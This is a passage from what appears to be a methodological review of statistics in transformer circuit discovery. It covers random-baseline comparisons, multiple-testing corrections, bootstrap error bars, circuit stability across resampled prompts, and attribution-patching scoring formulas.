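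Their equivalence and independence tests have the same reversed burden of proof, and they acknowledge not studying how often a bad circuit would pass. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences. Its measured dependence on the ablated circuit's complement rounds to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and Docstring circuits, which failed. These values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, but the small dataset may have helped the induction circuit pass.

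The p-value in the minimality test also reflects only one source of chance, the draw of reference edges. Every δ is measured on the same prompts, and the edges could rank differently on other prompts. Increasing the number of reference edges from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the p-value more precise but does not reduce the noise from the prompts.

The absolute value in δ causes a different problem. If removing an edge raises the score by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the mean drop is zero but δ is 0.5. Two other edges might have effects that follow a bell curve across prompts, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, but with mean drops of 0.05 and zero. Their δ values would be 0.401 and 0.399, so the test could barely distinguish them. An edge whose removal lowers the score by 0.05 on every prompt would have a δ of only 0.05 and rank far below both.

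This choice can be defended because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's answer on each prompt, and an edge that moves individual answers by 0.5 is part of how the model arrives at them. But δ then measures influence rather than damage, so a large δ is not evidence that the model needs the edge to do the task well.

The comparison also assumes that the added path is irrelevant, but a random path may run through a backup head that the original researchers left out, or through a head that lowers the right answer's score. The reference effects are then too large, and useful edges in the circuit look unnecessary. In a small circuit, as the Docstring case suggests, the random paths can instead do so little that almost any edge has a larger effect.

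Shi and colleagues present the test as a principled way to choose the threshold that ACDC calls τ. It improves on τ in that a rule that an edge must outrank 90% of random edges can carry over from KL divergence to logit difference, or from one task to another, while a τ of 0.05 means something different each time. But q* is also a cutoff, and there is no statistical reason to choose 0.9 over 0.8 or 0.99. Even if every edge in a circuit were exactly like the reference edges, about a tenth of them would rank above the 90% line.

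### How many random parts to draw

A single random draw is a poor reference because a researcher can't tell from it how much random draws vary. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one random set of heads, matched by layer to a set of interest in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, moved the outcome measure from a baseline of 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random sets averaged 8.02%, and none went above 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, another open model, the random sets agreed to within about one percentage point, so any single draw would have been adequate.

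Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. Some researchers look for heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, then test them by steering: they force the heads to attend to a chosen region and check whether the answer changes to match. Random sets of 100 heads, matched by layer, had steering scores from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies had each used a single random draw as their baseline. When Kadir and Sonntag compared each of their 12 discovered head sets with 20 random draws, none steered significantly better than random.

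The number of draws also limits what a researcher can prove. Shi and colleagues have a second, more flexible group of tests, which a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, a candidate must beat at least 96 to reject it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used this comparison with ten random circuits and a q* (the threshold fraction) of 0.8. By the binomial formula, a circuit that beat all ten would have p = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Ten draws are therefore too few to establish the 80% figure at the usual significance level, and at least 14 are needed.

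### Testing many parts at once

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who tests every edge or head in a model risks the same kind of false positive. With 100 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

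The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at 5% or less. But it guards only against wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, and in the minimality test a rejection means that an edge is unnecessary. The correction therefore makes it easier for a circuit to pass. A researcher who wants to show that each edge outranks 90% of random edges has to reverse the null hypothesis, and the correction then makes this harder to show. In the example with 100 circuit edges and 1,000 reference edges, an edge has to outrank about 868 reference edges to pass the minimality test, but about 931 to support the stronger claim. If it outranks a number in between, the data are not enough to conclude either that it is unnecessary or that it matters. With only ten reference edges, no result could support the stronger claim.

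Kadir and Sonntag's results show how correcting for multiple tests affects the number of random draws needed. Besides steering, they masked each set of heads so that it could not attend to the image, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall on mismatched images, where masking should do little. A head set that did more damage than all 20 of its random sets got p = 1/21, or 0.048. They then applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. With 12 head sets, 0.048 becomes 0.57, so 20 draws were too few for any head set to reach significance.

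For two of the head sets they drew 250 random sets instead. Both did more damage than all 250, which gives p = 1/251, or 0.048 after the correction multiplies it by 12. Both scores were also at least 17 standard deviations above the random average, so the result is much stronger than a p-value just under 0.05 suggests. At least two other head sets did more damage than all 20 of their random sets but were not significant after the correction. They could not have been, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 draws is 1/21, which the correction raises to 0.57.

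When there are hundreds of tests, a researcher may prefer to limit the proportion of findings that are false rather than the chance of getting any false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and counts it and all the smaller ones as significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it in their study of Pythia circuits. In one group of 160 tests, 38 remained significant, including all six in the category that used random baselines. If the procedure's assumptions hold, about two of 38 such findings would be false on average. This is reasonable for a broad survey, but it gives less protection to someone whose whole argument depends on one edge.

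### Which random parts to compare with

"Random" can mean many things, and the choice can change the verdict. The clearest example is the partial-necessity test of Shi and colleagues, which concerns the necessity of a whole circuit. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: P( ablating the circuit hurts faithfulness more than ablating a random circuit ) ≤ q*.

The test used two kinds of random circuit, both the same size as the candidate. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn only from edges outside the candidate, but the Docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model. The first version is easier to pass because whoever found the circuit had already set aside the edges outside it as unimportant. In the second, a random circuit can contain some of the candidate's edges, and then ablating it does some of the same damage.

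They next made the random circuits larger, expecting that ablating enough of the model would eventually do more harm than ablating the candidate circuit. For IOI and greater-than, it never did, and even ablating the entire model did less harm than ablating the candidate circuit alone. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation.

A likely reason is that when every edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt, the model is processing that prompt and gives a coherent answer to it. When a researcher ablates only the circuit, the model receives a mixture of two prompts, and its score can move further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's quality can't be judged solely by the damage from ablating it. The drop from removing a part and the drops from removing random parts may therefore both come partly from inconsistent inputs.

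The size of the random circuits also matters. In the sufficiency test, the small IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But even a random circuit that large can fail because it misses one important edge. If each edge has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit contains all of a given set of 50 edges about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Much of the candidate circuit's advantage may therefore come from its edges having been chosen together.

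Comparison with random circuits of matching sizes can still mislead if the results are pooled across sizes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) uses such a baseline to measure how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour lead to different claims about it. Across all sizes, 73% of pairs of discovered circuits gave conflicting claims, against 68% of random pairs, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than chance. But a random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of the model and can lead to only one claim, so two such circuits never conflict. When the comparison held circuit size fixed, the order reversed, with 27% conflicting pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

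A researcher can also choose comparison sets that are hard to beat. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest for distinguishing living from non-living things. The top 20 pass only if ablating them does more damage than ablating any of 100 sets drawn from edges ranked 21 to 200, and they passed in every model. Edges ranked just below the top probably have some relevance, so this comparison supports a stronger claim than one with edges drawn from the whole model. Failing the test, however, wouldn't have shown that the top 20 were unimportant.

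### Randomized models as the reference

All the comparisons so far take the random parts from the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead recommends running the same method on models with the same architecture but random weights, and checking whether the trained model's result stands out from theirs. The p-value follows the same formula as Huang's, with randomized models in place of random sets of heads.

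The demonstrations use probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of the information the probes found was already in the input words, and the random layers preserved it.

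The result for place names was more favourable to the trained model. In this test, the random copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. In the last layers of Pythia-160m, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations better than the random copies, so training had added something beyond the embeddings. A comparison with guessing would have attributed all of the explained variation to the later layers, including the part that the embeddings already explained.

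This reference is harder to use for ablation drops. A GPT-2 with random weights can't do the IOI task, so its average logit difference is close to zero and an ablation has no performance to reduce. Almost any useful head in the trained model would stand out by comparison. A stricter test would rerun the whole circuit search on each randomized model and compare the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. If the search finds equally faithful circuits in random networks, finding one in the trained model doesn't show much. Even then, it could be easy to find a faithful circuit in a model that gives nearly the same output on every prompt.

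*Dead Salmons* also lists milder kinds of randomization, such as resetting one block of the model, rotating its internal representations at random, shuffling the labels or using a checkpoint from partway through training. These keep more of the model's ability, so they may suit ablation better. Each tests a different alternative explanation, so researchers should report which one they used. The paper calls the tests of Shi and colleagues the closest existing version of its proposal, but those tests randomize edges within a trained model. They can show that a circuit is unusual for that model, but not that training was needed to produce it.

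### Better than random but not specific to the task

A part can do far more damage than random parts and still have no special connection with the task, because the model may need it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used an attribution method to pick the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in the picks for at least half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated it on 200 other prompts and computed

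necessity = [acc(random set ablated) − acc(circuit ablated)] / acc(intact model),

where acc is accuracy and the random set, matched in size and component types, comes from outside the circuit. Without this control, a large circuit would look necessary simply because removing any large part of a model does harm.

With EAP-IG, the average necessity was 0.56. Ablating the circuit lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points more than ablating the random set, with both drops measured as percentages of the intact model's accuracy. Necessity was clearly positive for every task except evaluating true-or-false expressions, so most of these circuits matter by the standard of this section so far.

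They then ablated the circuits of the other five tasks and compared the damage:

specificity gap = (accuracy task A loses when its own circuit goes) − (average accuracy task A loses when another task's circuit goes).

The average gap was 0.7 percentage points. For example, ablating the circuit for addition hurt addition hardly more than ablating the circuit for a science quiz. RelP, an attribution method that computes its gradients differently, gave a gap of 5.4 points, but its circuits had an average necessity of only 0.11. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single MLP neurons, the gaps rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP.

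The gap for components is low because the circuits are largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, whatever the prompt contains.

This overlap also creates a problem for the random control. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components for an addition prompt include 23.7 of them on average. For the average to be that high, at least 22 blocks must appear for half or more of the prompts, which places them in the circuit. At most four blocks are left outside it, too few for a random set with the same mix of components. The control must therefore have been weaker than the description implies, and some of the measured necessity may reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing other kinds of components.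 The small specificity gap doesn't depend on the control, and it was just as small in the two Llama models, whose circuits contain many more attention heads.

A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Cutting the power to a building stops the lifts and turns off the lights. The lifts need the power, but cutting it would teach an engineer little about how they work. Li and Subramani make a similar point when they suggest that models may generalize by reusing the same parts. A researcher can therefore rely on a comparison with random components to claim that the model needs a component for IOI, but claiming that the component carries out IOI also requires comparing the drop on IOI with the drops on other tasks.

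Some parts pass both comparisons. Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks share from those that only one of them uses, this time keeping only components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the components that addition didn't share removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

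Huang also used random heads to judge specificity, subtracting each head's drop on arithmetic problems from its drop on copying. The five chosen heads had a difference of 0.139, so about two-thirds of their 0.412 drop on copying also appeared on arithmetic. Random sets of five averaged 0.011, and 90% of them fell between −0.130 and 0.163, which gave the chosen heads a p-value of 0.078. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the chosen heads were clearly specific, with a p-value of 0.001. Huang then repeated the GPT-2 experiment once with the same model and its 144 heads, changing only the sample of prompts, which had 500 examples instead of 200. The heads selected for copying again had a clearly larger drop on copying than the random sets, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

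## The view that a drop is an estimate and needs an error bar

Huang's comparison of heads with random ones couldn't show whether the result would hold on other prompts, because every drop in it came from the same sample. On the third view, a measured drop is an estimate of the average drop over all the prompts that the researcher's claim covers, so the researcher should work out how far off it could be before deciding whether the drop matters.

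Méloux and colleagues make the most developed argument for this view. Write S(e, x, x′) for the effect of ablating edge e on prompt x with a replacement value from prompt x′. Finding a circuit then involves three things:

- the target μ(e), which is the average of S(e, x, x′) over all the pairs of prompts that could occur in the task
- the estimate Ŝ(e), which is the average over the pairs in the dataset
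- the circuit, which is what a selection rule, such as a cutoff, returns when the researcher applies it to the estimates for all edges.

Small errors matter most when a selection rule turns the measured drop into a yes or a no. Suppose the invented head from earlier has a true average drop of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the cutoff is 0.03. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so the measured drop falls below the cutoff 34% of the time. Two researchers who each drew their own 100 prompts would disagree about this head 45% of the time, even if neither made a mistake. With 2,500 prompts each, they would disagree about 4% of the time. Large drops are much less likely to fall below the cutoff by chance, so how much a circuit changes from sample to sample depends on how many edges have drops near the cutoff and how noisy each edge's measurement is.

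### Rerunning the search on resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured these changes in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original dataset, reran the whole EAP-IG search on each one, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. Their tables cover eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

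| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
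| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Published average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average of the five cases with all three | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The published averages don't all cover the same cases, because Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. On the five cases with all three results, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43.

The Jaccard index makes the overlap look smaller than most readers would expect. If two circuits have the same number of edges and share a fraction s of them, then J = s/(2 − s), or s = 2J/(1 + J). An index of 0.561 therefore means the two circuits share about 72% of their edges, and 0.43 means about 60%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8, which means about 89% of edges are shared.

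Of the eight cases, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task passes that test. In nearly every configuration Méloux and colleagues tried, its circuit was a single edge, so the perfect index means only that the search kept finding the same edge. Many of the other circuits were also tiny. The IOI circuits in the instruction-trained Llama had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. If two seven-edge circuits differ by one edge, their index is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 bar. In circuits of several hundred edges, swapping one edge hardly changes the index. A fixed bar is therefore much harder for small circuits to meet, and researchers should report the number of edges next to the index.

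The gap between the bootstrap and the new datasets is surprising, because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets. The two columns should roughly agree if the datasets are alike in size and content. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to a shift in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. A simpler explanation is that the original datasets differed from the new ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. Redrawing the same kind of prompt shouldn't have changed the quality of the circuits that much.

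In four of the eight bootstrap cases, the circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts or more. It isn't very troubling if a search that fails to find a working circuit fails differently each time. Greater-than is a better test because the Llama circuits there disagreed with the model on only 21% of prompts. Their indices were still 0.42 and 0.33, so circuits that mostly work can also change a great deal when the prompts change.

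### Which edges keep coming back

An average index doesn't show which edges a researcher can rely on. For example, circuits of 100 edges with an average index of 0.561 could all share the same 44 edges and fill the other 56 places from a pool of 112 borderline edges, each included half the time. With the same index, they could instead have no common core and draw all 100 edges from a pool of 139, each included 72% of the time. A researcher could make a confident claim about a particular edge only in the first case.

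To distinguish them, a researcher can count how often each edge appears across repeated runs. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers. They adapted ACDC to find a circuit for each class, such as zebras, and ran the search 20 times per class with a different sample of 128 images each time. Across the classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. This looks much more like a stable core with some edges that vary between runs than like edges selected at random.

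Such a frequency reflects only the kind of variation that the researcher introduced. In *CIRCUS* (2026), an edge's frequency is the share of pruning settings under which it survives, and the final circuit contains the edges that survive under all of them. This takes little compute because the attribution scores are computed only once. But every setting then uses scores from the same prompts and shares any sampling error in them, so an edge could survive under every setting and still disappear with new prompts.

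*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger assurance, a guarantee that the circuit will not change if someone edits the dataset by no more than a stated amount. This would protect against a few odd examples, but it is unlikely to cover a fresh sample, which replaces every example at once.

### A bootstrap interval for one drop

Rerunning a whole search 100 times takes a lot of compute, but a researcher who already has the drop on each prompt can calculate an interval for a single drop with almost none. The procedure for the invented head with 100 prompts is as follows.

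1. Run the intact and the ablated model on each prompt and store the 100 differences, d₁ to d₁₀₀. Their average is 0.05.
2. Draw 100 of these differences at random, with replacement. Some will come up several times, and about 37 won't come up at all.
3. Average the 100 differences drawn. This is what the mean drop might have been with another sample of prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 such averages, without running the model again.
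5. Sort them. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

The result should be about −0.05 to 0.15, the same as the formula gave. For a simple average of well-behaved numbers, the bootstrap has little advantage over the formula. It becomes useful for statistics whose intervals have no convenient formula, such as a median or a ratio of two averages.

Step 2 assumes that the prompts are independent, but IOI prompts share templates. Suppose that the head's standard deviation of 0.5 has two parts: its average drop differs between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the drops within a template vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). The researcher should then draw 15 templates with replacement in step 2 and take all the prompts that belong to each. With prompts spread evenly over the templates, the standard error is approximately

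√(0.3²/15 + 0.4²/n),

where n is the total number of prompts.

| Prompts | Standard error, prompts treated as independent | Standard error, templates resampled | 95% interval, templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.087 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.078 | −0.10 to 0.20 |

Using 25 times as many prompts hardly helps, because there are still only 15 templates. The head's drop, which seemed safely above zero with 2,500 prompts, is uncertain again. Even these intervals are slightly too narrow, because 15 templates is a small sample for a bootstrap.

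The right interval depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to generalize to other ways of writing an IOI prompt needs to resample templates. Someone who claims only that the head matters on these 15 templates can keep them fixed and resample prompts within each one. The standard error with 2,500 prompts is then 0.4/√2,500 = 0.008, and the interval is about 0.034 to 0.066, entirely above the 0.03 cutoff. The same measurements therefore support the narrow claim but not the broad one. Méloux and colleagues' target μ(e) is an average over a population of prompts, so an error bar has no clear meaning until the researcher specifies that population.

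Two other details can make an interval misleading. Shi and colleagues' δ is an average of absolute changes, so its interval always excludes zero, even if the edge has no effect on average. An interval also doesn't correct the upward bias from picking an edge for its large drop on the same prompts, so the researcher still has to measure the edge on separate prompts, as Huang did.

### Filtering edges by their intervals

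If some edges are in a circuit only by luck, one remedy is to remove those with uncertain scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried this on a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. They first computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples from the same task and looked for edges whose score was positive in some samples and negative in others. A negative score means that the edge works against the right answer. The sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. The other edges kept their sign, but their scores could still move back and forth across a cutoff.

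Their filter keeps an edge only if its bootstrap interval lies entirely beyond a fixed threshold. The benchmark grades the resulting circuits by plotting faithfulness against circuit size. The performance score is the area under that curve, so circuits that do better than the full model score higher. The distance score is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so any departure from the full model raises it, and lower is better.

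On the validation data, filtering improved the performance score in all six combinations of model and task but worsened the distance score in four of them. The worst case was Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. On the test data, where the filter was combined with a new way of assembling the circuit, the performance score improved in four of six combinations. Consistent edges seem to help a circuit get the answer right more than they help it behave like the model. Interpretability researchers usually want a circuit that behaves like the model, so the filter's record is mixed.

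The interval itself also has a mistake in it. With B bootstrap resamples, Nikankin and colleagues compute

mean ± 1.96 · σ/√B,

where σ is the standard deviation of the edge's score across the resamples. But each of those scores is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ is itself the standard error. Dividing it by √B gives the precision with which B resamples pin down the average of the original sample, which the researcher knows exactly anyway. The correct half-width is 1.96σ.

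With the ten resamples they used, the interval is too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For the invented head with 100 prompts, this formula would give an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08 instead of about −0.05 to 0.15, so the head's average would appear to be clearly above zero. An interval this narrow contains the true average less than half of the time, even though it is labeled a 95% interval.

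The mistake also makes the filter more lenient as the number of resamples grows. Going from 5 to 15 resamples shrinks every interval by a factor of about 1.7 with no new data, so more edges pass. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 resamples and found no consistent trend, though for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions the performance score fell from 1.39 to 1.25 and then to 1.08. Their results therefore don't show how well a filter with correct intervals would work. Such a filter would be easy to try, because an EAP-IG score is an average of per-prompt scores, which a researcher could store and resample thousands of times without running the model again.

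### A noise floor for comparing circuits

Researchers also need to know when a difference in faithfulness is too large to be sampling noise. Rai and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still worked on another version. For each version they took the circuit found on it and 200 test prompts, and then

1. drew two bootstrap resamples of the 200 prompts, independently of each other
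2. computed the circuit's faithfulness on each resample and took the absolute difference
3. repeated this 2,000 times
4. used the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

They counted a transfer as a failure only if the foreign circuit fell short of the native one by more than the larger of the two versions' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, and the usable floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. Without a floor, a researcher might have taken a gap of three or four points as a difference in mechanism, even though the same circuit can differ from itself by that much.

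For estimates with a bell-shaped error, the 95th percentile of the difference between two of them is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard errors. A floor of 5.6 points therefore corresponds to a standard error of about 2 points. This is a fairly cautious rule for Rai and colleagues' comparison, because they test both circuits on the same 200 prompts. If a prompt is hard for both circuits, much of its effect cancels out of the difference, but the floor is calculated as if the two estimates were unrelated. However, the floor doesn't measure how much the foreign circuit's faithfulness varies on the new prompts, which could be more than the native circuit's. Recomputing both circuits' faithfulness on the same resampled prompts would address both problems, because it gives an interval for the difference itself.

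The floor also holds each circuit fixed, so it leaves out the noise from finding it. Rai and colleagues report separately that circuits they found on two disjoint halves of the same version's prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.580. Two random sets of edges of that size would have an index of only 0.026, so the search is far from random, but about a quarter of the edges in each circuit were missing from the other. Someone who finds an index of 0.5 between two versions of a task should compare it with 0.580, not 1.

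One floor was about 122 points, and Rai and colleagues had to exclude the only comparison that used it. The denominator of faithfulness (the full model's score minus the score with everything ablated) was almost zero here, so a tiny change in the prompts could change the ratio greatly.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that the same thing happens with single prompts. Unfaithfulness is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. On one agreement prompt, it was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. The paper found that extreme values mostly occur on prompts where the full model's preference barely changes between the original and the corrupted prompt, which makes the denominator of faithfulness small.

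They therefore recommend summing the numerators and denominators separately over all prompts before dividing. Suppose a circuit falls 0.5 short of the model on each of two prompts, and the model's own effect is 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The unfaithfulness is 0.05 on the first and 5 on the second, which averages about 2.5. Dividing the total shortfall by the total effect gives 1/10.1, or about 0.1. The average of ratios would also have a very wide bootstrap interval, because it would depend mostly on how many times each resample included the second prompt.

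### More prompts or better scores

Researchers can shrink an error bar by using more prompts or a less noisy measurement. The number of prompts varies widely in practice. Some of the ACDC searches described earlier used only 50 to 128, while Rai and colleagues used 600 to find each circuit and Wu and colleagues used 1,000.

Fifty prompts are enough to measure one typical edge fairly well. If the standard deviation of the exact effect is half its mean, as Méloux and colleagues found, the standard error with 50 prompts is 7% of the mean. Ranking edges takes more prompts, because neighbouring edges in a ranking can have very similar effects. To have an 80% chance of telling apart two edges whose effects differ by 5%, a researcher would need about 1,600 prompts with exact effects, assuming the errors for the two edges are unrelated. With EAP scores whose standard deviation equals their mean,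 the number is about 6,300. None of the datasets above is that large. A top-k rule with a few dozen or a few hundred prompts will therefore often misorder neighbouring edges, even when it reliably finds the strongest ones.

Wu and colleagues work on the measurement instead. Their method, CEAP, replaces the formula that EAP-IG uses to score an edge with one called conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in K small steps. If a_k is the activation after k steps and g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, then

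EAP-IG score = [(a_K − a_0)/K] · Σ g_k

conductance = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k),

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1.

EAP-IG's formula treats the activation as moving by the same amount at every step, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change at that step. The difference matters when the activation moves a long way but the metric isn't responding to it.

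Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG's formula can put edges in the wrong order, using an example with two branches that add up to the output. In three equal stages, the activation on branch A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. The EAP-IG formula multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the total movement, 5/3, and gives 1.11. Branch B moves by 1 at each stage with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its contribution is 1, and both formulas give exactly that. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B contributes more. (The published proof gives both EAP-IG scores as three times these values, because it drops a factor of 1/3 when changing variables, but the order is the same.)

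To test whether conductance also makes circuits more stable, they drew four subsets of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and compared the four resulting circuits with each other. They did this for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, searching separately for each template. The CEAP circuits overlapped with each other as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, or more, across the circuit sizes they tried. Four subsets give only six pairs, which aren't independent, so the size of the improvement in any one case is uncertain. The consistent direction across models and tasks is better evidence of an improvement.

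Greater stability did not reliably bring greater faithfulness. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness partly because a method could get a perfect Jaccard index by returning the same circuit for every task. They attribute the lack of a reliable gain to the fact that both formulas score an edge while the whole network moves from one prompt to the other. Once the excluded edges are fixed at their corrupted values, the activations follow a different path, and the scores no longer quite apply.

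### Errors that resampling can't detect

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways that attribution patching on single components can give an important component a score near zero.

The first occurs when a head attends almost entirely to one token. A small change in the head's query then barely affects its attention, so the gradient is nearly zero. But replacing the query with its value from another prompt is a large change and can shift the head's attention elsewhere. If the head's attention is this concentrated on every prompt, the score will be close to zero every time, and a bootstrap will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

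The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For the second, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at each layer in turn, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the results. They recommend then running the actual ablation on the highest-scoring components to remove false positives.

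That still leaves the components that scored low, and there may be far too many to check one by one. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could ablate on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Kramár and colleagues instead ablate random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. A component with a large effect should shift the result whenever a subset includes it, so the runs with and without it should differ on average. If no such differences appear, any missed component probably has an effect below a certain size.

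This error bar is unusual and useful because it applies to what the researcher left out of the circuit, which is what a claim of completeness is about. Most of the intervals in this section describe edges already under consideration. The bound is harder to interpret when components interact. If a subset contains both a head and its backup, its effect includes damage that ablating either one alone would not cause.

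### What size of drop matters

A defender of fixed cutoffs can accept all of this and reply that a narrow interval doesn't determine what size of drop matters. Suppose a researcher runs enough prompts, from enough templates, to put the invented head's drop between 0.049 and 0.051. Someone with a cutoff of 0.03 keeps the head, and someone with a cutoff of 0.10 removes it. Both are certain of their verdicts, so running more prompts won't resolve their disagreement.

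The reply is correct, and it also applies to comparisons with random parts, which need their own cutoff. The interval adds a third possible verdict, that the data can't yet settle whether the head passes. At 100 prompts, a researcher would have to reach that verdict with either person's cutoff.

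## Whether a verdict survives a change of metric or ablation

Running more prompts makes the estimate of a drop more precise, but only for the chosen metric and ablation. Another reasonable choice may reverse the verdict. One view is that such a verdict was never reliable. Méloux and colleagues lean toward this view when they ask researchers to disclose if a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Miller and colleagues use a clear example to argue that researchers who use different methods are asking different questions and should expect different answers.

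In one of the two compiled transformers that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, the verdict on an edge depends on the type of ablation. The model reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x's, so for y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4. The edge runs straight from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the program uses it only for each letter's position in the sequence. Zero ablation removes this positional information, so the edge is judged necessary. Resample ablation takes the replacement from another sequence, where the third letter is still third, so the positional information is preserved and the edge is judged dispensable.

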